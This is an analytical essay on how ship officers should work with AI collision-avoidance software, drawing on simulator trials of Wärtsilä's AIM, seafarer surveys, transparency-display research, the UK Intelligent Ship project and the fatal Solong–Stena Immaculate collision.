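In one of the simulated encounters, for example, off the Swedish coast at Halland, a ship called Alpha was overtaking another, Charlie, about three miles away, and both had land close on their starboard side. A third ship, Bravo, was approaching head-on from twelve miles. Rule 14 requires two power-driven ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard. The software on Alpha's bridge treated Charlie as the main problem and proposed a turn to port, away from the land. This was defensible, since Bravo was still far off. However, the software on Bravo's bridge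 proposed the starboard turn required by Rule 14. If both officers had accepted, the two ships would have moved towards the same side and turned a head-on meeting into a crossing one.

Most of the navigators on Alpha instead overtook Charlie on its port side, with almost no radio calls. They relied on Bravo's officer to see that Alpha and Charlie had no room and to turn far enough to starboard for both. Weber and colleagues concede that such conduct may break the COLREGs, and they ask whether anyone should program it into an algorithm. The example supports the view that officers can solve problems the rules leave open. But their plan depended on an assumption about how a stranger would act, and these officers had all trained at Swedish maritime academies. An officer with different habits might not have made room.

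### Who holds this view

Many navigators hold some version of this view. One participant at Chalmers called the software a supportive tool in the hands of a good navigator, "but not more than that". The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, started a project with Lloyd's Register Foundation in 2025 to collect seafarers' experience of new technology. According to the Institute's *STEER Project* (2026), the project began from the premise that people are excellent decision makers when they have the right information and technology. The project is still too young to have tested that premise.

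Nautilus International, a union for maritime professionals, wants the law to require qualified human oversight wherever AI influences safety-critical decisions. Its director of organising, Martyn Gray, describes a person using all the support AI offers to make an informed, human decision (McPherson, 2026). The union also wants a legal right to training during working hours. It openly links oversight to jobs and careers, so its members have an interest in the outcome, though this does not make the safety argument wrong. In a 2018 Nautilus Federation survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals, cited by Weber and colleagues, 85% saw unmanned, remotely controlled ships as a threat to safety, but more than 60% thought automation could make parts of shipping safer if companies introduced it slowly.

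Makers use similar language. Anschütz presents its collision-avoidance system as a "virtual backup officer" that supports the crew's decisions, according to Ferry Shipping News' *Smart collision avoidance for ferries and passenger vessels*. In Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation*, a manager at the company says full autonomy is not necessarily the goal, but the article also describes the software's decision-making as one of three building blocks of full autonomy. Makers may favour advisory systems only while their customers have to keep an officer on the bridge.

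Anschütz also cites studies that attribute 75–96% of maritime incidents to human error, which seems to weaken the case for giving a human the final decision. A defender of advice-only systems can answer that these figures include the accidents people caused but not those they prevented. Weber and colleagues cite a narrower figure, that violations of the COLREGs cause 56% of collisions. If that is right, software that applies the rules literally could catch a good share of officers' mistakes while leaving the decision to them.

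### How AIM gives its advice

Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) is the best-studied example of such a system. It receives the ship's heading, speed and satellite position, AIS messages and, when connected, radar tracks. It also uses the electronic chart, the planned route, and data on how the ship handles, such as its loading, stopping ability and turning circle. Wärtsilä did not disclose the algorithm to the researchers in detail, but says the algorithm combines the COLREGs with patterns learned from how real vessels behave in ports.

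Ordinary radar has long had a trial-manoeuvre function, in which the officer enters a course and sees whether it would be safe. AIM tries the possible manoeuvres itself and proposes the best one. The officer controls this with three settings. The CPA limit is the distance to keep from other ships, the TCPA limit determines how early AIM makes a suggestion, and the "action time" is the minimum delay before the proposed manoeuvre starts. If AIM cannot find a manoeuvre that respects the CPA limit, it lowers the limit and notifies the officer.

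These settings strongly affect the advice. The table shows the crossing encounter under three TCPA limits, with a CPA limit of half a mile and again assuming that ships turn instantly.

| TCPA limit | Distance between the ships when a suggestion can first appear | Smallest starboard turn that gives a CPA of half a mile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 minutes | 8.5 miles | 7° |
| 17 minutes | 6 miles | 10° |
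| 10 minutes | 3.5 miles | 16° |

An early suggestion leaves more time for checking, but the turn it calls for may be too small to satisfy Rule 8, because the other ship's officer might not notice it. AIM may well propose more than the minimum turn, but an officer who sets a long TCPA limit should still check that the turn is large enough. Companies that tune such software for a particular ship face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) warn in *COLREG 2* that the effects of tuning are basically unknown without in-depth understanding and testing of the algorithm.

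AIM automatically shows its top recommendation as a highlighted tile beside the chart and a blue line for the new track. A dashed red line points to the ship that the manoeuvre is mainly meant to avoid. Other tiles show alternatives, such as slowing down or turning the other way. Before choosing, the officer can press "play ahead" to see where the ships would end up if every other ship kept its course and speed. The preview therefore doesn't show what would happen if another ship slowed down.

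Once the officer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the ship's monitored route. AIM checks for charted dangers in a corridor 0.2 miles wide along the route. If the autopilot is following the route, the ship then turns without further action, but the officer normally has to change speed by hand. If the officer ignores the suggestion, AIM keeps producing new ones as traffic changes, and these can differ a lot from the first.

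Wärtsilä first supplied AIM to shore-based traffic centres, including one in Varna, Bulgaria, in December 2019 (Wärtsilä's *Bulgaria VTMIS*), and planned to sell it for ships' bridges later. The company's product page, *Marine navigation solutions and voyage data*, lists its chart system, route planner and track control but does not mention AIM.

### Nineteen navigators in the simulator

The Chalmers trials took place in November and December 2020. The participants were nineteen Swedish men, including seven final-year students, four instructors, two pilots and only three working ship's officers. Fifteen already felt positive about decision support. They navigated from three connected bridges and met ships steered by one another in three encounters of about 25 minutes. Everyone sailed both with and without AIM, but nobody sailed the same encounter twice. There were 30 individual runs without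 AIM and 33 with it, all in calm, clear weather. For technical reasons, AIM received AIS data but no radar data.

Before each run, participants wrote down which ship they would act for, what they would do and what they expected the others to do. Weber and colleagues compared these plans with AIM's initial suggestions and with the ships' tracks.

| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Navigator and AIM chose the same main ship to avoid | 44 of 56 |
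| Navigator planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM's first suggestion | 40 of 55 |
| Navigator kept to the plan, fully or with adjustments | 51 of 58 |
| Navigator correctly or roughly predicted another ship's manoeuvre | 67 of 109 |
| AIM probably influenced the manoeuvre | 11 of 29 |

In 23 of the 40 matching plans, the navigator meant to act later than AIM suggested and with a larger change of course or speed. The agreement may also be somewhat inflated. According to one passage of the report, the instructor switched AIM on after the participants had written their plans, but another passage lists AIM among the sources they used for planning.

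The researchers judged that AIM had probably influenced a navigator when he dropped his own plan and did what the system had suggested. This happened in more than a third of the runs they could judge, even though the navigators had been introduced to AIM only that day. Advice can therefore change what officers do, but nobody scored whether the new manoeuvres were safer than the ones they replaced.

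The navigators' predictions are a problem for this view, which relies on the officer's judgement of other ships. Even with only three ships and good visibility, the navigators were wrong in 42 of 109 cases. They said that relations between the other ships mattered, but often seem not to have considered them closely. No dangerous situation resulted, because they adjusted as they went along. On this evidence, officers are better at adapting to other ships than at predicting what those ships will do.

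*Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports group interviews held afterwards with the same men. They found AIM very easy to use, and most wanted it on their own bridge. They valued "play ahead" most, because it is hard to work out in one's head when to return to the original route. Several compared AIM to a colleague, calling it a "buddy", a "co-pilot" or a "thought checker".

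The navigators' opinion of AIM depended on its early suggestions in the run. If these conflicted with a navigator's plan, he usually dismissed AIM, sometimes as dangerous. If they matched his plan, he was more tolerant of later suggestions that did not. People naturally judge colleagues this way, but it works poorly for software because a correct suggestion about one ship is little evidence that AIM has the right data on the next.

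Participants also misread some of the advice. AIM's alternatives included a full circle meant for emergencies, and some participants took it for an ordinary option because the screen didn't mark it as an emergency manoeuvre. In two of the encounters, Charlie only had to hold its course and speed, but the display also suggested a manoeuvre, which confused several navigators. This manoeuvre was a last resort, at least fifteen minutes ahead, in case the other ships failed to give way. Participants called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know why it made each suggestion, but they worried about having too much to read. One newer navigator objected to adding another screen when officers already don't know most of the functions in ECDIS.

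These trials form part of the research in *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022), which involved 65 bridge officers and 16 shore traffic operators in Sweden and Britain between 2017 and 2022. The participants expected decision support to change their work, though not necessarily as its designers intended, and Aylward found gaps between how designers imagine the work and how people do it. Another of her projects tested tools that let ships exchange planned routes. Users found several of them useful, but although the tools only advised, they changed working practices in ways that could affect communication, workload and situation awareness.

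### What seafarers told a survey in 2026

A newer survey from Antwerp, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026), reached more people but did not include observing them at work. It ran from December 2025 to mid-April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

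Respondents imagined they were a master whom the officer had called late. They first looked at still images of a chart display and AIS traffic, and described what concerned them and what they would do. They then saw the same images with the output of a "maritime assistant", which showed a decision and how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. The researchers had prepared this output in advance, and no working AI was involved. The first scenario was a clear encounter, and the second added four vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy.

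Trust was neutral to mildly favourable. On a five-point scale, the typical respondent disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable (median 2) but was neutral on statements of positive trust (median 3). Answers barely differed between the two scenarios, and neither age nor sea experience made a statistically significant difference. Most respondents also said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do.

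That last answer does not prove that respondents would think independently. The assistant never gave bad advice, and most respondents had already given the expected answer before seeing its advice, so they had little reason to change anything. People who say they would think for themselves may also act differently at four in the morning. A hundred other people dropped out of the survey, most of them within ten minutes, and the 66 who remained may not be typical.

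The written comments are more useful. Some respondents thought the assistant would give young officers confidence, or free up time to consider factors it could not know about. Others feared that the officer "would stop thinking by himself" and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. They also mentioned failed sensors, false satellite positions and encounters that develop in several stages. The Chalmers navigators had raised similar worries about complacency and lost skill, so the concern extends beyond one product.

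### Can a right to decide become a habit of accepting?

The most serious objection to advice only is automation complacency. The officer keeps full authority but may stop judging the suggestions, so that over time the software in effect chooses the manoeuvres. Suppose AIM has made sound suggestions on every watch for three months, and then a false AIS signal produces a bad one that looks just like the others. To reject it, the officer has to doubt it, check it and work out another manoeuvre. Accepting it takes one press, after which the autopilot, following the route, will turn the ship.

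The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) proposes that IMO develop performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment. It warns that opaque systems may lead crews to accept wrong data without question, or to ignore valid warnings because they distrust the system. The second danger also matters for this view, because an officer who rejects all of the system's advice gains nothing from it.

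Supporters of advice-only systems can reasonably answer part of this objection. They argue that officers have faced the same temptation with radar and ECDIS, and that the remedy is to teach navigation thoroughly and practise it. The navigators at Chalmers insisted that courses on AI should not displace basic skills, and that makers should not market such systems for tired, inexperienced or poorly trained officers. Supporters can add that officers would have even less reason to check manoeuvres if the software executed them. Only experiments with deliberately wrong advice can show how often officers catch it.

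Training helps less on a quiet night, when even a well-trained officer may see no point in checking. A sounder safeguard is for the officer to form a plan first and then compare it with AIM's suggestion, as the participants did when they used AIM best. Disagreement then prompts the officer to look again. But the researchers made participants write a plan before every run. Nobody makes officers do this on a real bridge, where AIM displays its first choice without being asked. A manufacturer could hide the suggestion until the officer requests it, while still sounding an alarm for the approaching ship. That would protect the officer's judgement, but it would delay help when the officer has noticed the danger late and needs it at once.

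## View two: the officer supervises a system that shows its reasoning

An officer who forms a plan before looking at the screen protects their own judgement but has to do all the planning. Supporters of a second view would give that work to the system. It plans the manoeuvre, displays its reasons and, in most versions, carries the manoeuvre out, while the officer watches and can change or stop it. The officer is still responsible for the ship, and can only meet that responsibility if the display gives enough information to judge the plan.

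### The case for supervising an open plan

Software can recalculate the CPA of every tracked vessel every few seconds for a whole watch, and test dozens of manoeuvres against all of them. People are worse at this, and the navigators at Chalmers often misjudged another ship's next move even with only three ships involved. An officer who no longer has to do the geometry has more time to consider information unavailable to the system, such as the fact that a particular ferry always turns at the next buoy.

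Displayed reasoning can also expose mistakes that a bare recommendation would hide. Suppose a trawler with its nets out crosses from own ship's port side at night, and the system takes it for an ordinary cargo ship. The system would plan to hold course, which looks reasonable. But if the display labels the trawler as a motor vessel that must give way, the officer can compare the label with the view from the window. A green light above a white one means the vessel is trawling, so the officer can tell that the label is wrong and that own ship must keep clear.

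An officer who knows the reasons for a plan can also correct it instead of rejecting it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a paper on military robots and planning software, describes an agent that bases its plan on three constraints. The operator, who has newer information, tells it to ignore one. On a bridge, the system might rule out a larger turn to starboard because of a naval exercise, when the officer has heard by radio that the exercise ended an hour ago. If the display shows this constraint, the officer can remove it and get a better plan in seconds.

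To supervise the system, the officer needs to see what it has detected, how it applies the rules, what it will do next and how certain its conclusions are. Showing everything at once would make the useful information hard to find, so a designer has to choose what to show and in what order.

### From eleven navigators to three layers

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, and his colleagues have worked out the most detailed version of this view for collision avoidance. His doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, summarises their method, which starts with how officers work today. Starting there is sensible because designers and navigators can see the work differently. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Alsos, 2024) drew on interviews with nine designers and with five navigators aboard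 two partly automated ferries, and reported that the designers' idea of working with AI differed from the navigators' own accounts.

The researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work, and studied the COLREGs. They used goal-directed task analysis, which breaks a job into goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information needed for each decision. To avoid a collision, for example, an officer has to decide which ship gives way, which requires knowing the other ship's bearing, its type and the visibility. The researchers analysed ordinary navigation this way, then asked how the information needs change when a system does the work. A supervisor still has to know which ship gives way, but also needs to know the system's assessment of this.

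The resulting list did not specify what to show first, so the researchers sorted it by the four stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (Van de Merwe, 2023) uses that model to decide which information to disclose as well as which stages to automate. Detection produces a set of objects, analysis produces a picture of the risks, and planning produces a set of intended actions. The last stage only executes the plan, so it has no reasoning to display.

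In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) then order the layers, starting with the decision and working backwards. They argue that a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and then why it chose that manoeuvre. They therefore treat the decision and the planned action as the minimum, with the other layers in support.

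Finally, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues drew the displays and tested them with navigators, as they describe in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. A navigator built 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator, and two others spent a day and a half checking whether the situations were realistic. In a second workshop, two navigators talked through five situations with the layers added.

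The published drawings show a head-on meeting in which own ship plans a 12-degree turn to starboard. Even the minimum display is useful here, because an officer can see at once that 12 degrees may be too small to meet Rule 8, which requires a turn large enough for the other ship to notice. The table applies the same layers to the crossing encounter.

| Layer | What the display would show | What the officer can check |
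| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | The letters "GW" for give way, a turn to 030° at an unchanged 15 knots, and the planned track for the next 18 minutes, which is 4.5 miles long | Whether the turn goes the right way and is large enough |
| Analysis | The other ship in red, marked as a crossing motor vessel with a CPA of zero in 17 minutes. Any ship that matters during the turn in orange. A ring showing where own ship has room to manoeuvre in the next six minutes | Whether this is the right ship to avoid, whether its type is correct, and whether the system has considered the yacht to starboard |
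| Detection | Every detected object in a green circle with its type, and the status of each sensor | Whether the officer can see a vessel that the system has missed |

Showing the decision layer first helps a busy officer, but seeing the answer before the evidence may discourage the officer from forming an independent view. The worst errors often start at detection, in the layer an officer would open last. In the example of the false AIS signal, the decision layer would show a ship holding its course, and the analysis layer would show a comfortable CPA of one mile. Even the sensor status might look normal, because the AIS receiver is working properly although the signal is false. The officer would see the error only if the display showed separate radar and AIS symbols.

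The traffic situations were also simpler than real traffic. Own ship was in conflict with only one other ship at a time and never had to give way to one while standing on for another. The researchers left out bad weather and technical failures, and in the second workshop they asked navigators how the system would solve the conflict rather than how they would solve it themselves. This was a reasonable way to test whether a display is clear, but an officer may understand a plan and still fail to notice that it is wrong. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on the layers with 34 navigators, which found better situation awareness.

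### Showing the future and its uncertainty

The three layers above say little about how sure the system is. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, deals with this directly. Jessie Chen and colleagues published it in 2014 for soldiers working with robots and planning software. It takes the three levels of situation awareness and asks what an agent must communicate to support each one:

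- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. In the crossing encounter, it would be the intention to give way by turning to 030°.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as Rule 15 and the shallow water that rules out a larger turn.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

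A person builds situation awareness in sequence, since it is hard to understand what a ship is doing before noticing it. But the levels of the SAT model are independent, so a designer can show a forecast without the reasoning behind it.

Level 3 matters most in the crossing encounter. The 30° turn gives a passing distance of 1.55 miles if the other ship keeps its speed, but only 0.43 miles if it halves its speed. A display that shows only the 1.55 is correct on its own assumptions but gives the officer false comfort. If it shows both figures, the officer knows to watch for the other ship slowing down after the turn. One SAT display, for a robot that carries supplies for soldiers, drew a halo around objects whose position was uncertain. A ship's display could do the same around the other vessel's predicted position, with the halo growing as the forecast reaches further ahead.

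A halo that includes only measurement error will be too small just when the other ship does something unexpected. A system can calculate the spread of its radar measurements fairly well, but it has no comparable way to calculate the chance that a nervous officer on another ship will slow down. On a merchant bridge, it may be better for the system to show a few plausible actions by the other ship, with the passing distance for each, than to show a percentage.

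### Which explanation answers a navigator's questions?

Besides layered displays, another common kind of explanation is feature importance, which estimates how much each input contributed to the system's output. In *From Sea to System*, Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025) planned their survey of mariners around a "maritime assistant" that displays its decision and the input that contributed most to it.

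One simple way to calculate importance is to change one input at a time and see how far the output moves. In the crossing encounter, if the other ship's speed is one knot higher than the system's estimate, the CPA rises from zero to about 0.19 miles. A five-degree error in its course raises the CPA to 0.26 miles, but a two-degree error raises it to only 0.10. Course is therefore more important than speed if the designer compares five degrees with one knot, but less important if the designer compares two degrees with one knot. Better methods change many inputs together, but they also depend on a choice of what to compare with, and an officer can't see that choice in a bar chart.

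More seriously, a read-out such as "course 60%, speed 40%" leaves out what an officer with a ship at 045° wants to know: which ship the turn is for, who has to give way, how far off they will pass and what could go wrong. The layered display shows the first three, and SAT's third level adds the last. Zhang and colleagues also recommend displays that trace a decision back to the collision rule behind it. The officer can then look out of the window to check a reason such as "Rule 15, other ship to starboard", which they could not do with a percentage.

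Feature importance can also show developers that a system relies mostly on AIS to estimate where ships are, in which case they should worry about false signals. Investigators may want the same figures after an accident. A simple warning on the bridge that a track is based on AIS alone would also help. But for the officer on watch, layers of explanation that follow the navigator's own questions are clearly better than feature importance.

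The system's explanations are trustworthy only if they show the reasons the software actually used. When a planner simulates a set of manoeuvres and scores each one, as in the method Christensen and colleagues described, the display can take its reasons directly from those scores. When a neural network selects the manoeuvre, a second program may have to work out which rule the manoeuvre fits. The officer would then see a plausible justification for a turn that was selected on other grounds.

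A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, found that some transparency seemed to improve operators' performance but that too much could harm it. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports a tendency toward passive decision-making in maritime tests. Van de Merwe adds that transparency has little effect if the person has no means of control. An officer who can see why the ship is about to turn the wrong way therefore also needs a quick way to stop the turn.

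### Is the system a teammate?

Researchers who favour this view often call the system a teammate instead of a tool. Van de Merwe uses a definition of teaming that requires people and automated systems to depend on each other and coordinate to finish a task. A radar is a tool because it doesn't adjust its work to what the officer is doing. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the word "teammate" implies that each side can predict and redirect the other, and that both understand the task in the same way.

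On a bridge, mutual prediction would mean that the officer knows the system will start its turn at six miles, and that the system detects when the officer has already started one. A shared goal would include things that collision software usually leaves out, such as reaching the pilot station by six o'clock. Each side would also account for the other's limits. Van de Merwe distinguishes knowing an agent in general, such as that its camera is poor in rain, from knowing its current condition, such as that there is salt on the lens. An officer could learn the general limits in training but would need a display to see the current ones.

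The officer would also have to give the system information. For example, the officer might enter that the engine can manage only ten knots, and the system would drop every plan that needs more. Zhang and colleagues go further and propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state in real time and adjusts what it explains, and when. That could spare a busy officer some reading, but it could also rearrange the screen at a critical moment, or hide important evidence because it had estimated the officer's workload wrongly.

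The main objection to calling the system a teammate is that it has no responsibility. A lookout who falls asleep risks their job and their life, but the software has nothing at stake, and its "goals" are weights chosen by a programmer ashore. Calling it a teammate may also encourage officers to trust it as they would a person. Some of the navigators at Chalmers were calling AIM a "buddy" after a day's use. After a collision, an owner might find it convenient to blame the "team", although the law recognises only the people in it.

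Defenders can reply that they are describing coordination, not moral status. Even among people, responsibility on a bridge is very unequal, yet the helmsman still counts as part of the team. Tate and Cooke take a middle position in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*. They say that treating machine agents as human is potentially dangerous, but that operators have to learn an agent's limits and build trust in it as they would with a new colleague.

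The defenders of the "teammate" idea are right about how the system should be designed, but the objection to the word is sound. Everything useful in the idea can be written as an ordinary requirement, such as showing the next three steps of the plan or letting the officer enter an engine limit. A master's standing orders would do better to call it a system, because "teammate" blurs the difference in responsibility between the officer and the system, which is the difference that matters most after an accident.

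### Britain's Intelligent Ship

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, tried such teams at a larger scale in its Intelligent Ship project. *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes the second phase, which ended in March 2022. Contractors connected about ten AI applications in a simulated warship. The officer of the watch worked with several of them to monitor and update the route, including a navigation agent called TacNav, a planner that raised an alert when the ship strayed from its mission, and an engine manager.

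These agents' requirements can conflict. TacNav may propose a turn to avoid a ship while the weapons software needs a heading that keeps a target in view. The project built another AI agent to arbitrate between them. A merchant ship could have a milder conflict if its fuel adviser and its collision-avoidance system recommended different courses. Today, the officer settles such a disagreement and so knows that it happened. If software settles it, the display has to show the rejected course as well, or the officer won't know that the recommended course is a compromise.

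*Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) reports a comparison of two ways to arrange AI agents. In the first, each agent was a separate aid, and the human operators carried information between them. In the second, the agents exchanged information directly and worked as what the project called an equal "team of AIs". Operators felt less hurried when the agents were connected, but they had less situation awareness during planning and transit and were less inclined to trust the system. Their awareness may have fallen because they no longer learned information by carrying it between agents.

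This evidence is weak. It comes from only five runs with a handful of experienced officers, and the agents and displays varied widely in quality. The connected runs also came first, so operators may have improved with practice before they used the separate aids. Cooke and Tate call the results indicative. The project's later call for proposals, *The Intelligent Ship competition document*, acknowledges that the human operators in the first two phases had been "effectively overlaid onto the system".

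The operators' behavior during the trials is more informative. In the first two events, they kept asking one another aloud whether the system was carrying out its tasks, because many automatic processes gave them little confirmation. The contractor built a dashboard to provide it, but the servers could not run the dashboard alongside the other software in the final trial. Tate and Cooke add that operators' trust and awareness were affected when they could not tell whether an agent had failed to find a plan or was still calculating. In the crossing encounter, the ships close by about a third of a mile every minute, so an officer looking at an empty panel needs to know whether to wait or start planning alone.

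Rolls-Royce's engine manager, the Artificial Chief Engineer, could act on its own and inform the operator, act after a delay unless the operator objected, or wait for approval. Mansor reports in *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* that users found the display clear when the system acted on its own. When they had to veto or approve a decision, almost the same display gave them too little information, and what it gave was hard to interpret quickly. The number of users was again too small for statistics, but the result makes sense because a person who must answer for a decision needs more evidence than one who is only being kept informed. A maker who adds a veto button to an automatic collision-avoidance system so that an officer can supervise it would therefore have to redesign the rest of the screen too.

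## View three: the system keeps the quiet watches and calls an officer

Someone still has to look at a display, even if it explains the system's reasoning well. On an ocean passage, an officer can stand a four-hour night watch without meeting a ship that requires action. Supporters of a third view see little point in having a person supervise software during such watches. They would let the system keep the lookout in quiet conditions while the officer rests or does other work, with an alarm to call the officer to the bridge when something changes.

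### The argument from boredom

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. A camera system that detects ships takes over a dull job, but monitoring that system is even duller for the officer. A lookout sees lights on the horizon most nights, whereas a good detection system may run for weeks without a serious miss. The problem grows as the software improves, because the officer has even less reason to check it.

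A camera works as well in the fourth hour of a watch as in the first. Maritime Journal's *Fatigue, collisions and understaffed crews* lists watchkeepers falling asleep, being distracted by phones and coming on watch drunk among the risks, and a camera avoids all three. Supporters would therefore have software keep the watch on the empty ocean and a rested officer keep it in straits and harbour approaches.

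Supporters most like to quote Andrew Moll, Britain's Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents. In the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) *Annual Report 2024* (2025), he wrote that significant collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of decreasing. He thought recent cases indicated a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers". He called people poor monitors and noted that they can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them, citing a study by British and Danish investigators of how ECDIS is used.

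In a one-paragraph statement, Moll promised only that the Branch would explore the problem in future investigations. The statement contains no measurements of attention and does not recommend handing the watch to machines. Others have read more into it. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025) attributes to the Branch the view that traditional watchkeeping is increasingly misaligned with digital bridges. Zelim, a maritime safety technology company, responded by recommending AI-powered cameras with real-time alerts, according to Bensalhia's *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (2025).

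Moll's observation that people monitor badly supports giving software more of the monitoring. But Moll also observes that crews leave warning functions switched off, and they may do the same with a new warning system.

### Solong and Stena Immaculate

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong, bound from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, hit the tanker Stena Immaculate at full speed. The tanker was anchored off the Humber estuary with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel aboard. The collision caused an explosion and fire, and killed Mark Pernia, an able seaman who was at Solong's bow.

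Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, had been alone on watch since seven that morning. The tanker's second officer was on a twelve-hour anchor watch that had begun around midnight. The shipping news outlet Riviera reports the Branch's interim finding that neither ship had a dedicated lookout. The tanker's operator, Crowley, replied that ships at anchor have different watch requirements and that its crew had met them (The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*).

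A London jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026 (Reuters, *Russian captain found guilty over crew member's death in US tanker crash*, 2026). Three days later the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, after deciding what had happened on the bridge. The table combines the judge's ruling with the prosecutors' evidence on when the tanker became visible (The Maritime Executive, *Prosecutors Assert Stena Immaculate Collision Was Entirely Avoidable*).

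| Time before the collision | Distance at 16 knots | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 47 minutes | 12.5 miles | Motin probably stops keeping a proper lookout |
| About 36 minutes | 9.6 miles | The tanker comes within reach of Solong's radar |
| About 19 minutes | 5.1 miles | The tanker becomes visible on the horizon |
| About 4 minutes | 1 mile | Motin, by his own account, tries to turn |
| Just under 2 minutes | 0.5 miles | Motin, by his own account, decides against an emergency stop |

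Motin told the court that he had identified the risk eight miles away, watched the tanker by eye from about three miles and planned to turn at one. He said he then failed to switch from autopilot to manual steering, misread the buttons and concluded that the steering had broken down. The judge, Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, did not believe him and thought it more likely that he had kept no proper lookout and had not noticed the tanker until the impact or moments before. For a minute after the collision, Motin did nothing except pull back the throttle, and he did not mention a steering problem to his crew after they abandoned ship.

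The accident supports machine watchkeeping more strongly if Motin never saw the tanker, because an electronic lookout could then have saved the ship. A large, stationary steel tanker dead ahead is about the easiest target for such a system to detect, and an alarm at five miles would have left 19 minutes to turn. But by Motin's account, he already knew about the tanker and failed at the steering controls. He would have learned nothing new from another alarm, and an officer called from a cabin would have had to use the same buttons.

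Baker's version is more convincing, so the Solong case is good evidence for automatic detection. It is much weaker evidence for leaving a bridge empty, because the ship was approaching an anchorage, where even supporters of this view would want an officer on the bridge.

MAIB's final report on Solong does not appear to be out yet, so the court's findings are the fullest account for now. But the trial dealt with one man's conduct, and the investigators may have more to add about why a ship with three deck officers was run this way.

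### What a watch alarm can detect

Solong carried a bridge navigational watch alarm system, which SOLAS requires. The officer has to press a reset button at set intervals, usually between three and twelve minutes. If the officer doesn't press it, the system sounds a warning on the bridge, then an alarm for the master or another officer. It can then alert the rest of the crew.

Prosecutors said Motin had turned the system off. Baker found that Motin routinely sailed without it, knowingly breaking SOLAS. A discussion on the gCaptain forum, *Manslaughter Trial Begins for Captain of Solong Involved in Fiery Collision*, quotes a Yorkshire Post court report that he had the only key. Giving the master the key makes sense when it stops a junior officer from silencing the alarm to doze, but it gives no protection on a ship where the master also stands a watch.

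Baker called it speculative whether the alarm would have prevented the collision and made no finding. The system registers only whether someone has pressed the button, so it can detect that an officer has fallen asleep, collapsed or left the bridge, but it has no information about traffic. An officer who is talking or reading can press the button every few minutes and still not know about the tanker ahead. At 16 knots, a ship covers 3.2 miles in a twelve-minute interval. The chief engineer and the cook spent 20 to 30 minutes on the bridge with Motin during the period when he was probably not looking out. If he was talking to them, he could easily have kept pressing the button, although the sound of the alarm might have made him look up.

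The alarm would be more useful against fatigue. In June 2025 the trawler Crystal Stream hit an underwater obstruction in a Scottish loch just after midnight, with the skipper alone on watch and highly likely fatigued, according to MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream (LH 147)* (2026). IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026) explains that the boat had a watch alarm, but it was not operating and nobody had connected it to the autopilot. If the two are connected, the alarm can start whenever the autopilot does.

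David McFarlane, a marine safety consultant, suggests an alarm that comes on automatically when a ship leaves port. In the BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash*, he estimates that an international rule could take four to ten years. The automatic alarm would remove the problem of the master's key, but an officer could still press the button without looking out of the window.

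Radar and ECDIS have alarms that depend on the traffic instead. A radar tracking the tanker, with limits of half a mile for CPA and twelve minutes for TCPA, would have sounded at 3.2 miles. In July 2025, the British shipping regulator told crews to set such alarms to support a proper lookout but not to replace it (MCA, 2025). An electronic lookout adds cameras to these alarms and sends the call beyond the bridge.

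### Collisions with other causes

Moll called for rethinking the watch because of the Solong collision and two others. The Branch was still investigating one of these, between the cargo ships Verity and Polesie, when he wrote. He did not count the fatal collision between Scot Carrier and Karin Høj as a reason for a rethink, because he attributed it simply to poor watchkeeping practices.

Verity and Polesie collided in October 2023 in the German Bight, in a traffic separation scheme, where ships follow one-way lanes. Verity sank and five people died. MAIB found in its final report, *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026), that both watchkeepers were willing to pass too close, and that when they acted, they did so too late and without making their intentions clear. The report does not describe bored officers who failed to notice a ship, so a machine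 that detected the other ship would have given them little new information. A machine that called the master whenever the predicted passing distance fell below a fixed limit might have helped, if the master had set the limit and come at once.

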